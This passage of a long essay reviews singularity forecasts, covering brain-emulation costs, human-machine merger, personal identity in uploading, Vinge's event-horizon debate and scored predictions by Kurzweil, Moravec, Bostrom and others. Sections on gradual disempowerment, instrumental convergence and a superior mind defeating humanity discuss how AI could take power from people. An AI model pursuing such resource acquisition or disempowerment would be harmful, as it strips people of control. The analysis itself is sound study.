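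Learning is harder still to emulate. Most models keep their connections fixed, so according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. To build an em that could hold a job, engineers would have to understand how cells change over days and weeks, and nobody can yet observe those changes synapse by synapse across a living brain.

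### What a copy would cost

Estimates of the cost of mapping a brain have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and checking the images by hand another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and about $100 million would be enough, because researchers can enlarge the tissue, mark neurons in different colours and leave most of the checking to AI.

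His estimate is about $1.40 a neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion. *Will whole brain emulation matter* gives a similar figure for today's electron microscopes, but only about $4 billion for an optimised system using enlarged tissue. Its author relied heavily on Claude for the calculations, and nobody has built such a system, so these are rough guesses.

Schons expects the first human emulation in the next few decades. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The field's past promises are a reason for caution. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised to simulate a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*.

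Computing power alone would not have been enough to fulfill that promise. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, taking ten hours to run five minutes of brain activity. But they had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the network was the size of a human brain but did not copy any particular person's brain.

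### Why AI came first

The builders of language models did not need a map of the brain, and they also had far better data than neuroscientists have. The internet already held an enormous amount of text, and a training program could check its guess at each word against what the writer had written. Neuroscientists' most complete recording of an adult animal covers about half of a worm's neurons for a few minutes.

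Funding widened AI's lead over brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If governments had spent that much on scanning brains since 2008, emulation might not be so far behind. But companies could make money from language models long before the models matched a person, and they can make very little from a partial brain map.

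The early arrival of AI undermines Hanson's scenario the most. *Will whole brain emulation matter* estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips. If each emulation needed 20,000, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations. If one chip cost $2 an hour to rent, running an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. Chips will get cheaper for both emulations and AI, and the post concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work.

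AI could still help people make copies of themselves. It could take over checking brain maps, though not the slicing, staining and imaging. According to the post, a first human emulation would take six months even with superintelligent help if everything works, and more realistically over a year.

Kurzweil's scenario fits this order better, because he always expected human-level machines a few years before nanobots. People can also get many of the benefits of a merger now by typing or talking to AI, so a healthy person has less reason to accept brain surgery.

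### The slow part of the system

A person who merges with a much faster machine may hold it back. Suppose an AI takes one second to work out a step and its human partner takes ten seconds to consider it, for a total of eleven seconds. If the AI becomes a hundred times as fast, the pair still needs just over ten seconds. An equally fast rival AI working without a human needs a hundredth of a second, so it is about a thousand times as fast as the pair.

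Chess at first offered an encouraging example of people working with machines. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament open to human-machine teams, much like the ones Vinge had proposed, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seldom improves their moves.

One reply is that people do not need to approve every step. A company director sets goals and reads summaries, and the staff do the rest. This saves time, but the director has to trust the summaries and is managing the staff rather than merging with them. Another reply is that speed matters less when the work depends on slow events. If a drug trial takes two years, ten seconds of human thought makes no practical difference. That should protect a role for people in some fields for a long time, provided their judgement still adds something.

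Kurzweil replies that the machine part will eventually do most of the thinking. This removes the delay only if the machine part can act without waiting for the biological part. The merged person can then keep up, but mostly because a machine is doing the thinking, so it matters whether that machine is still the same person.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if no AI tried to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot run without human participation. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income and can strike. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work more cheaply, people lose the influence that came from being needed.

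Competition then pushes each institution in the same direction. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and the rival uses its profits to lobby for weaker rules. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and it can use AI to shape what they believe. Kulveit and colleagues differ from Yudkowsky in stressing that making each AI obey its owner would not solve the problem, because the owners face the same pressures.

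Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose people start with all the income, and their incomes double while the economy grows a hundredfold. They are richer than before, but they now have only 2 per cent of the income and little say in what the economy produces, so their disempowerment is relative. It becomes absolute if AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, because the doubled income buys only a fifth as much of either as it used to.

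Moravec trusted voters to prevent this by taxing robot companies. His example, the Gulf oil states, shows that people can live comfortably on the work of others. But these states' governments depend more on oil than on taxing their citizens, and the citizens have little power to replace them, as *Gradual Disempowerment* would predict.

Pensioners in democracies are a better example for Moravec, since they do little paid work and still have considerable political power. But their countries depend on other people's work, and nobody has seen a democracy in which almost no one's work is needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stalled while companies still needed many human workers, those workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

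### Whether the copy is the same person

Merging or copying saves someone from being left behind only if the person survives it. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined an operation meant to remove doubt about survival. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon measures a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient can press a button to switch between the real layer and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

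The button is less useful than it seems, because a program that behaves exactly like the tissue will make the patient say that nothing has changed, whether or not this is true.

Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern, not a particular set of atoms. The body constantly replaces its material, much as the water in a stream changes while the shape of the current stays the same. He also recognizes an objection to this view. If someone scanned him in his sleep, built a perfect copy and announced that the old Ray was no longer needed, he would not agree to die. Even though the copy would have the same pattern, he would still exist and want to live.

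In his 2010 paper, Chalmers examined both kinds of case, but first asked whether an upload would be conscious at all. If a person's neurons were replaced one at a time with chips that did the same job, their consciousness would have to vanish at a single replacement, fade while they sincerely denied it, or remain. Chalmers found the first two implausible and concluded that it would probably remain. The argument is persuasive if chips can reproduce everything that matters about a neuron, but people who think consciousness depends on living tissue deny that they can.

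An upload could be conscious without being the same person as the original. If a scan leaves the original alive, the copy seems to be someone else, and killing the original afterwards would not change that. This suggests that destructive scanning is a way of dying. But suppose doctors replace 1 per cent of a brain with artificial parts each month. The person seems to survive each replacement, so after 100 months the same person should still be there, with no biological brain left.

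Chalmers thought both arguments had some force, but he was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement. He said he would happily choose it over remaining in an increasingly slow biological body. But many small steps can add up to a large change, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain. A mind that has become software can also be copied. Two copies that then lead different lives cannot both be one person, even though each has an equal claim to be the original. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from similar cases that what matters is the continuation of a person's memories and character, which can occur in more than one successor.

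Hanson's forecast does not depend on whether a person survives uploading, since an employer cares only whether the em can do the job. But the method matters a lot to anyone hoping to live through the transition. Every method that can now map the synapses of a whole brain requires a dead brain, and Chalmers's argument for survival is weakest in that case. Gradual replacement would need devices that can measure neurons in a living brain and take over their work, and those are at least as far off as Kurzweil's nanobots.

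## Can a world of greater minds be described in advance?

Moravec, Kurzweil, Hanson and Yudkowsky all describe what happens after greater minds appear. If Vinge was right that human models of the world fail at that point, none of them can know that any of it will happen.

In 1998 Hanson organised a debate about Vinge's claim. According to his introduction, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Minsky and Moravec. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each of them. The discussion then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September.

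Bostrom, one of the thirteen, pointed out that the claim is strong if taken literally. It means that we know little about the post-human world and cannot find out more, so nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of creating superintelligence to another. Vinge did not go that far. He wrote in his replies that if the takeoff is soft, speculating about superhumans is "a matter of life and death".

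### Finney's insects

Vinge compared people trying to understand post-humans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hal Finney drew a more hopeful conclusion from a similar comparison with insects. In a post collected in Finney et al., he wrote that an insect probably understands nothing, but its instincts amount to a simple model of the world. He thought the fair test was whether this model predicts people as well as it predicts everything else the insect deals with.

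Insects do quite well by that test. Butterflies flee from large animals, including humans, and some humans do try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive among people. Finney thought we might likewise predict a few simple things about post-humans, even if we could not understand most of their mental life.

His argument refutes the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing about a greater one. But insects' instincts evolved over a vast number of generations, as those that reacted badly died. People would have no such history with post-humans. The instincts also work only against familiar dangers. A butterfly can dodge a child with a net, but it has no defence against the far greater threat of a farmer who decides to plough up the meadow.

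### Hanson's question about speed

Hanson took Vinge's argument about faster simulations to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had then become enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress.

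Finney replied that computers might still account for too little of the world's thinking power to make a difference. He added that within a few decades they could have more of it than all human brains combined, and later thousands or millions of times more. Hanson answered that even if computers dominated the economy and kept improving at their usual rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. He was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

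The speed of progress affects how soon the world becomes hard to imagine. Hanson accepted that our descendants' world might be very difficult to picture after another billion years of progress. He thought Vinge's claim was radical because it put such a change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Yudkowsky argued against him that anyone who agrees the world would be unrecognisable after a million years of progress accepts that it can become unknowable and disputes only the date. Machines that think a million times as fast as people would do a million years of thinking in one calendar year, though Hanson's doubts about whether faster thinking produces proportionally faster progress would still apply.

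### The claim Vinge would defend

Vinge answered on 16 September with the two statements that made Hanson give up. The second, that progress would become qualitatively less understandable, is very hard to test, because Vinge gave no measure of how understandable an advance is. People could count the same new machine as confirmation because it surprised them, or as refutation because they later understood the explanation. Yudkowsky also saw the difficulty, and in a message Hanson quoted, he called Vinge's view correct but too abstract to debate without a specific model.

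Vinge offered more to test in his replies to the commentators, where he named three signs of whether superhuman minds are coming. None would show whether people could understand those minds. The first sign was how programmers build large systems. If they kept designing every step, he would bet on the software problem preventing a singularity. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, he thought a singularity was more likely. Today's trained neural networks fit the second description. The other two signs were leading research groups no longer being short of scientists and lasting unemployment caused by technology.

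Vinge also admitted that he had no decisive argument for complete unknowability, though his intuition still favoured it. But he increasingly found it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, while a vast unconscious part sorted and combined information for it. Such a creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

Mike Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that the singularity is only a horizon, which recedes as people become more intelligent. Vinge agreed that it might look that way to someone who became superhuman. But he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and doubted that the same person would still exist to see it. He noted that a child develops from an embryo, yet the change is too great to describe as a moving horizon.

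Damien Sullivan thought that companies and markets had already produced superhuman intelligence, since no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. He added that people could merge their thinking abilities so completely that a novelist couldn't imagine their lives, while an economist would see only a modest rise in output. Hanson's measure of progress could therefore miss the change Vinge had in mind.

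### Understanding a mind and predicting it

Hanson's main objection to the goldfish comparison was that people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly. Greg Egan, an Australian science-fiction writer, makes a similar argument from computing in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Once a computer can perform a few basic operations, it can carry out any calculation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Egan's 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he kept swapping floppy disks. He suspects the same is true of minds, and that with enough patience and "a very large notebook", people could understand whatever a billion-year-old alien civilisation had to tell them.

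Readers of the interview doubted that patience and a notebook would be enough. One argued that understanding a complicated relationship requires holding many parts of it in mind at once. In another discussion, *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, a participant wrote that a mind could be incomprehensible without differing from ours in kind, and imagined thousands of Einsteins running at a thousand times human speed. Each would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. A person retracing one Einstein's work at human speed would fall almost a year further behind each year.

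Even if Egan is right, people who can understand an explanation may still be unable to predict what it explains. A beginner may follow a grandmaster's account of a brilliant move without having foreseen it.

In *Orphanogenesis* (Egan 1997), the opening chapter of Egan's novel *Diaspora*, software grows new minds from a "seed" of a billion short instruction codes. It keeps maps of the changes that earlier minds have shown to be safe. But usually the only reliable way to learn what an untried change will do is to run every computation the altered seed would perform, which means creating the mind. So the designers cannot predict the result even though they know all the rules. The makers of the first superintelligence would be in a worse position, because they would have no earlier minds of its kind to show them which changes are safe.

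### Three schools that share a word

Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger version.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil and others |
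| Event horizon | Improving on human intelligence will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally intelligent mind could know what a superhuman one will do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can make themselves more intelligent still | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, and intelligence surges far beyond the human level before it reaches physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

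Yudkowsky argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the computers of 2099. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because the forecaster is guessing what greater minds will do, and the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because those minds would improve computers much faster than people have. These two strong claims also conflict with each other, since anyone who expects a surge towards physical limits is predicting the behaviour of greater minds.

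Vinge could still use hardware trends to date the singularity, because people would be building the computers until then. By 1998 he was publicly defending something close to the core claim, so the strong claim that Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge's school went further than Vinge was prepared to argue.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky illustrated the strong event-horizon claim with chess. To know where Deep Blue will move, you must play as well as Deep Blue. But anyone can predict that it will beat a beginner. Chess ratings even put a number on such predictions. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected share of the points is

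1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

In chess, a player with a 400-point Elo lead has an expected score of 91 per cent, and a player with an 800-point lead has one of 99 per cent. Elo ratings are calculated from past results, so one can forecast the score without knowing the moves.

This shows that we can sometimes predict what a greater mind will achieve without predicting how. It is also a good answer to people who refuse to believe that an AI could defeat humanity until someone explains exactly how. But the prediction works in chess because the rules are fixed, everyone knows what the players want, and their strength has been measured in earlier games. Greater intelligence also does not help in every game. In noughts and crosses, one of the examples Hutter uses to discuss limits on intelligence, two players who know the best strategy always draw, however intelligent they are.

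The most important unknown about a post-human mind is what it wants. In his 1998 comment, Bostrom suggested working this out from the values of its makers. That helps only if they succeed in giving it those values, which Yudkowsky now considers very unlikely. Bostrom also recognised that knowing the goal might not be enough, because it could be hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would serve it best. Just as a chess spectator can correctly predict the winner without knowing which pieces will be left on the board, someone could correctly predict that such a mind will achieve its goal and still not know whether people may survive.

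### Keeping greater minds off the page

Novelists have found ways to write about the post-human world without describing it. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), humanity disappears in the twenty-third century while the characters are in suspended animation. They wake to an empty Earth and argue about what happened, but Vinge never has to show it.

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), set tens of thousands of years from now, changes the laws of nature. Vinge divides the galaxy into Zones, and superhuman minds can exist only in the outermost. In the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, technical progress levels off within a few hundred years, and people remember our time as the "era of failed dreams". Vinge said the Zones let him try out different possibilities. He also suggested that people might mistake a superhuman creation for a force of nature, and gave the Zones as an example.

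Vinge described post-human life more directly in a short essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention. He compared it to bacteria, which exchange genes across species, and to companies, whose knowledge can survive their failure. The essay imagines billions of the merging minds from his 1993 paper, with the losers of a competition continuing as part of the result. He wrote that this need not be a cruel world, but his comparison concerns minds inside the network and gives little indication of how they would treat people who stayed outside.

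Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century, roughly a decade at a time. Its first part is called "Slow Takeoff". According to John Walker's review on Fourmilab, computing power grows exponentially until machines have turned much of the solar system's matter into computers. The economy becomes a system called Economics 2.0, in which unmodified humans cannot compete. Those who alter their minds enough to take part are no longer recognisably human, and the family ends up among the refugees.

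Stross assumes, as Kurzweil does, that computing trends continue, but he does not assume that people benefit. He can describe how much computing power exists in each decade without describing what the greatest minds do with it. Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, notes that people have always understood an economy as a way of meeting human needs. Stross's Economics 2.0 does not do this, so we could not infer how people live from even an accurate forecast of its growth.

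Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) assumes almost the opposite. According to Egan's summary, it opens in 2975, when most life in the solar system runs as software on computer networks called polises. People with biological bodies still live on Earth, and the software citizens think hundreds of times as fast as they do. Yet after nine centuries there has been no runaway explosion, and most citizens regard colonising the galaxy as childish. The catastrophe is a collision of two neutron stars, seven million years earlier than anyone expected, and its radiation devastates Earth.

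The critic Russell Letson observed in Locus' *Roundtable on Greg Egan* (2012) that Egan's characters can redesign themselves however they like, but that readers necessarily follow the ones who remain recognisable. The stranger minds appear only in glimpses, as they do in Vinge and Stross, so these writers' novels are better guides to how a post-human world might look from outside than to what its leading minds would think.

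### What can still be said

Physical limits are the safest basis for prediction, because a greater mind cannot change them, though it might discover that we had misunderstood them. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit. To a mind running a million times as fast as ours, that would feel like more than thirty years. A computer of that size would have to think slowly as one mind or divide into many fast minds that seldom communicated.

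Physical limits also rule out some kinds of lasting growth. By Kurzweil's figures, the computers of 2005 could double in power about 110 times before reaching those limits, which would take about nine years at one doubling a month. Adding more machines could extend this growth for a while, but a civilisation cannot spread faster than light, so it could not keep doubling its supply of matter every month.

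Hutter points out that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so outsiders might not recognise a superhuman society as intelligent. They should still be able to measure its general physical properties, such as how much heat it gives off, without understanding the minds involved.

Predictions about resources also depend on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that most goals give a mind reasons to acquire matter and energy. Even if the thesis is true, it does not settle where the minds would go. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better computers, from an outward one, which takes over more and more matter. The outward kind is the greater threat to people, because they could only flee until it overtook them. Different predictions about where the minds would go are consistent with the same physics. In 1998 Bostrom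 expected superintelligence to colonise space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, while Stross's greatest minds stay close to their star because leaving would cut them off from most of the computing power there.

Arguments from selection need even stronger assumptions. Hutter argues that minds which want resources will gain more of them and spread, so they will soon make up most of any society of competing minds. By this reasoning, a few ambitious citizens should have transformed the peaceful world of *Diaspora* long before 2975. But selection works only if there are many independent minds, they pass on their differences, and nothing stops the ambitious ones. Hutter accepts that a world government or a single collective mind might produce a very different society.

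Vinge's objection defeats forecasts about post-human values, institutions and daily life. Moravec had no good basis for expecting his space-dwelling machines to be decent, and Kurzweil had none for promising people "devoted servants". Hanson's forecast about ems avoids the objection because ems are copies of human minds, but it stops when minds begin to differ greatly from ours. Hanson has quoted Vinge as saying that one of Hanson's articles avoided "much of the distracting weirdness", but that some "necessarily leaks" into the later part.

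Yudkowsky's forecast is defensible only as the conditional claim that people will probably die if a mind far more capable than everyone else wants something incompatible with human life. Vinge's objection does not settle whether any mind will want such a thing. Not knowing a mind's goals gives us no reason to expect either kindness or hostility, so an argument for expecting disaster has to rest on how people build the machines.

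## The predicted dates and what has happened

By December 2026, several of the dates these writers gave had passed, and others were a few years away. In the oldest prediction, from 1965, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably appear within the twentieth century and transform society. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

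| Author | Year of prediction | Event | Date | Basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | His own judgement | Missed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Computing power of a brain | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 | The retina and the falling price of computing | Both met early |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level robots | About 2028 | The same | Open |
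| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Within 30 years, and not before 2005 or after 2030 | Hardware trends | 30 years ended in 2023, range still open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Computing speeds and an estimate for the brain | Missed, and withdrawn long before |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | Superhuman AI built by his own institute | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Judgement about the project | Missed |
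| Moravec | 1998 | Computing power of a brain for $1,000 | 2020s | A larger estimate for the brain | Nearly met |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Hardware trends and progress in neuroscience | Open |
| Hanson | 1998 | New growth mode | 2067 to 2120 in one paper, about 2150 in another | Earlier growth modes | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Price-performance and brain research | Open |
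| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | A threshold for total machine intelligence | Open, with hardware behind schedule |
| Legg | 2011 | Human-level AI | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 | Growth in computing and data | Most likely year passed, mean still open |
| Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues | 2025 | AI better than any human at AI research | September 2027 | AI speeding up its own development | Open, with progress slower than in the story |

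Some of these forecasts are less definite in the original than in later summaries. Vinge's paper gives two deadlines, one of thirty years, which passed in March 2023, and an outer limit of 2030, which most people now quote.

Bostrom explained in 2008 that he had meant only to present the case for an early date, and that he gave superintelligence less than a 50 per cent chance by 2033. In 2004 Moravec recalled predicting a $10,000 computer with the power of a brain by about 2020 or 2030, but in his book he predicted a $1,000 computer by 2030.

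### Grouping the dates by event

These dates refer to different events, so ranking them from earliest to latest would be misleading. A computer can have enough power for human-level AI years before anyone writes the program, and human-level AI might exist for years before superintelligence does. Moravec separated the hardware from the AI in a single paper, where he expected suitable hardware in the 2020s but said in a graph caption only that humanlike robots would be possible before the middle of the century.

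| Event | Predicted dates | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of a brain | Bostrom: 2004 to 2008 on a low estimate, 2015 to 2024 on a high one. Moravec: before 2010 for $10 million, 2020s for $1,000. Kurzweil: about 2020, or 2025 on his more cautious reckoning, for $1,000 | Bostrom right, Moravec right or close, Kurzweil far too early |
| Human-level AI | Legg: 2025 to 2028. Moravec: about 2028. Kurzweil: 2029 | No agreed case yet |
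| Superhuman AI | Good: by 2000. Yudkowsky: 2008 or 2010, then 2021. *AI 2027*: late 2027. Vinge: by 2030. Bostrom: by 2033 | The three earliest dates missed |
| Transformed humanity or economy | Kurzweil: 2045. Hanson: 2067 to about 2150 | Too early to judge |

The predicted dates for human-level AI look close together even though Moravec published his 23 years before Legg, but they are not independent. Moravec and Kurzweil both extrapolated the falling price of computing, although Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was a hundred times Moravec's 1998 estimate. Legg took his trends from Kurzweil.

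Vinge and Kurzweil disagree less about AI than their dates of 2030 and 2045 suggest. Kurzweil expects a human-level machine by 2029 and then allows sixteen years for people to merge with its successors. Vinge's forecast has no such interval because he expected superhuman intelligence to follow human-level AI very quickly.

The hardware forecasts have the best record. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 trillion operations a second. His low estimate of the brain's speed was Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup>, about six doublings away. For the high estimate he multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. He rounded the result, 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, to 10<sup>17</sup>, another ten doublings away. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the low figure in 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed the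 high one in 2018. Both dates fall within the ranges he predicted.

Moravec's hardware forecasts also did well. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, the speed he had estimated for the brain in 1988. Sony's PlayStation 5, a games console that cost $499 in 2020, has about the same speed. His larger estimate of 1998 requires 100 trillion operations a second for $1,000, and the graphics card used above to check Kurzweil's forecast provides about half of that at ordinary precision. Graphics chips are less flexible than the general-purpose computers Moravec had in mind, so the comparison makes his forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they were.

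The software forecasts were much less successful. Bostrom made what he called a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. He also wrote that backpropagation, the usual method of training artificial neural networks, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers now use it to train language models with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. If superintelligence arrives by 2033, it will probably come from a method that Bostrom considered unpromising.

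Every predicted date for superhuman AI that has passed was too early. This doesn't show that forecasters are always too optimistic, because we can't tell which predictions were too late until the event happens. Someone who said in 1999 that human-level AI was two centuries away has not yet been proved wrong, but may have made a much larger error than Kurzweil.

### Kurzweil's own score

Kurzweil is unusual in having published hundreds of dated predictions about everyday technology, which people can check long before 2029. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the 147 predictions for 2009 that he counted in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a few years. The first two groups make up 86 per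 cent of the total, and the entirely correct predictions alone make up 78 per cent.

Earlier that year, Kurzweil had counted 108 predictions for 2009 in the same book and claimed that 102 of them, or 94 per cent, were correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, later counted 172 predictions. The totals differ because the two men divided the text into predictions differently, which can change the score a good deal.

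A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's account of his first grading, gave an example of how the score can depend on the way predictions are counted. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is one failure and one success if counted as two predictions, but a failure if counted as one, because the part that required foresight was wrong.

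For that first grading, nine volunteers marked the 172 statements as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. They judged 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, put those figures at 30 and 57 per cent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

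In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019. He divided them into 105 statements and asked for volunteers to judge the world as it had been in 2019. Of the 46 who signed up, 34 returned grades and 24 of these graded every statement. Together they made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results:

| Verdict | Share |
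|---|---|
| True | 12 per cent |
| Weakly true | 12 per cent |
| Cannot decide | 10 per cent |
| Weakly false | 15 per cent |
| False | 52 per cent |

Only 24 per cent of these predictions were rated more true than false, compared with 42 per cent of the ten-year predictions. All the graders agreed that five statements were false, all about virtual reality or artificial touch. For example, Kurzweil expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that the other person would seem physically present. The two most accurate statements were that a human underclass would still exist, and that privacy would remain a major issue even though people used almost unbreakable encryption.

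The graders were volunteers from an online community with its own views about Kurzweil, and they could not look up every obscure product. But for the correct figure to be 86 per cent rather than 24, they would have had to misjudge most of the list. They did not grade comparable predictions by other people, so their result cannot show whether Kurzweil did better or worse than his contemporaries. Armstrong strongly suspected that most people would have done a lot worse.

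Some of the predictions may simply have been early. Remote teaching and meetings were already normal when the volunteers graded the predictions in the spring of 2020, but Armstrong had asked them to judge 2019, and a pandemic had caused the change, not a sudden advance in technology. One reader noticed that Kurzweil's forecasts about software had held up better than those about hardware and biology. Translation apps and live captions had recently become practical, and neural networks were in wide use. This is mildly encouraging for his 2029 date, which is mainly a forecast about software.

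### A computer in your clothes

One of the disputed predictions for 2009 says that personal computers come in many sizes and shapes and are "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Kurzweil counts it as true. He cites music players that people wear as pins, health monitors woven into underwear, computers in hearing aids and phones in shirt pockets. The verdict depends on three expressions:

- **"Personal computers."** If these include any device with a processor that serves one person, a hearing aid qualifies. If they must run programs of the user's choice, it does not.
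- **"Embedded in."** A monitor woven into a vest is embedded in clothing. A phone in a pocket is only carried there.
- **"Commonly."** Plenty of people carried phones in 2009, but very few wore computerised underwear.

The prediction is true if all three terms have their broadest meanings. A strict reading of "embedded" leaves mainly hearing aids and a few specialised garments, which are hard to call common. The broad reading also has a problem, which IEEE Spectrum pointed out about a similar claim. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would be so small by 2010 that they would disappear. If smartphones count as that disappearance, it had already happened when he spoke, since people in the audience probably had them in their pockets.

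Kurzweil is also inconsistent about how common something must be for a prediction to count as correct. He defended his prediction about displays that project images directly onto the eye by saying he had never claimed they would be common. That is a fair reply for the displays, but he did use the word "common" in his prediction about clothing and jewellery. Forecasters who want a reliable score should say in advance how many people must own the thing and what counts as owning one.

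### Always about twenty years away

In 2012 Armstrong also published an analysis, with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute, of 257 statements about the future of AI that the institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Among the rest was Hanson's 1994 essay, which they classed as a conditional prediction because it describes what would happen if someone built AI that was cheap to run and easy to copy, not when that would happen.

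More than a third of the dated predictions placed human-level AI about 15 to 25 years after the forecaster was writing. The pattern was much the same for experts, non-experts, and old predictions that had already failed. Charles Platt was therefore roughly right when he complained to Vinge that AI was always thirty years away. A date about twenty years away is soon enough to interest readers, but few will remember to check it.

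The best-known writers mostly predicted dates more than twenty years away. Good allowed 35 years, Moravec 40, Bostrom 35, Kurzweil 30 and Yudkowsky 25, with a date of 2021. Legg's dates were 14 and 17 years away. A habit of saying "twenty years" is no evidence that the latest people to say it are wrong. A prediction of 15 to 25 years made in 2012 meant 2027 to 2037, a range that includes many of today's forecasts.

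Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, which is sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. They compared the predicted dates with the years in which the forecasters could expect to die, and found no tendency for the dates to fall just before those years. Kurzweil is often suspected of this, but he would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so his second date is too late for a man with an ordinary lifespan.

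The sample includes only published predictions, and someone who expects AI in 2150 has less reason to publish one, so it reflects the views of public forecasters better than those of researchers as a whole. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh looked more closely at five cases, including Kurzweil's 1999 book and the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name. They found that experts were generally overconfident.

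### Forecasts made in 2026

Recent forecasters usually define the event more carefully, but their definitions still differ. People often compare figures from three groups. Metaculus, a website, combines its users' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on short-term questions. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*.

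| Forecast | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI, July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, does well on a school mathematics exam and a test of everyday reasoning, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo of AI Futures, automated coder, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 |
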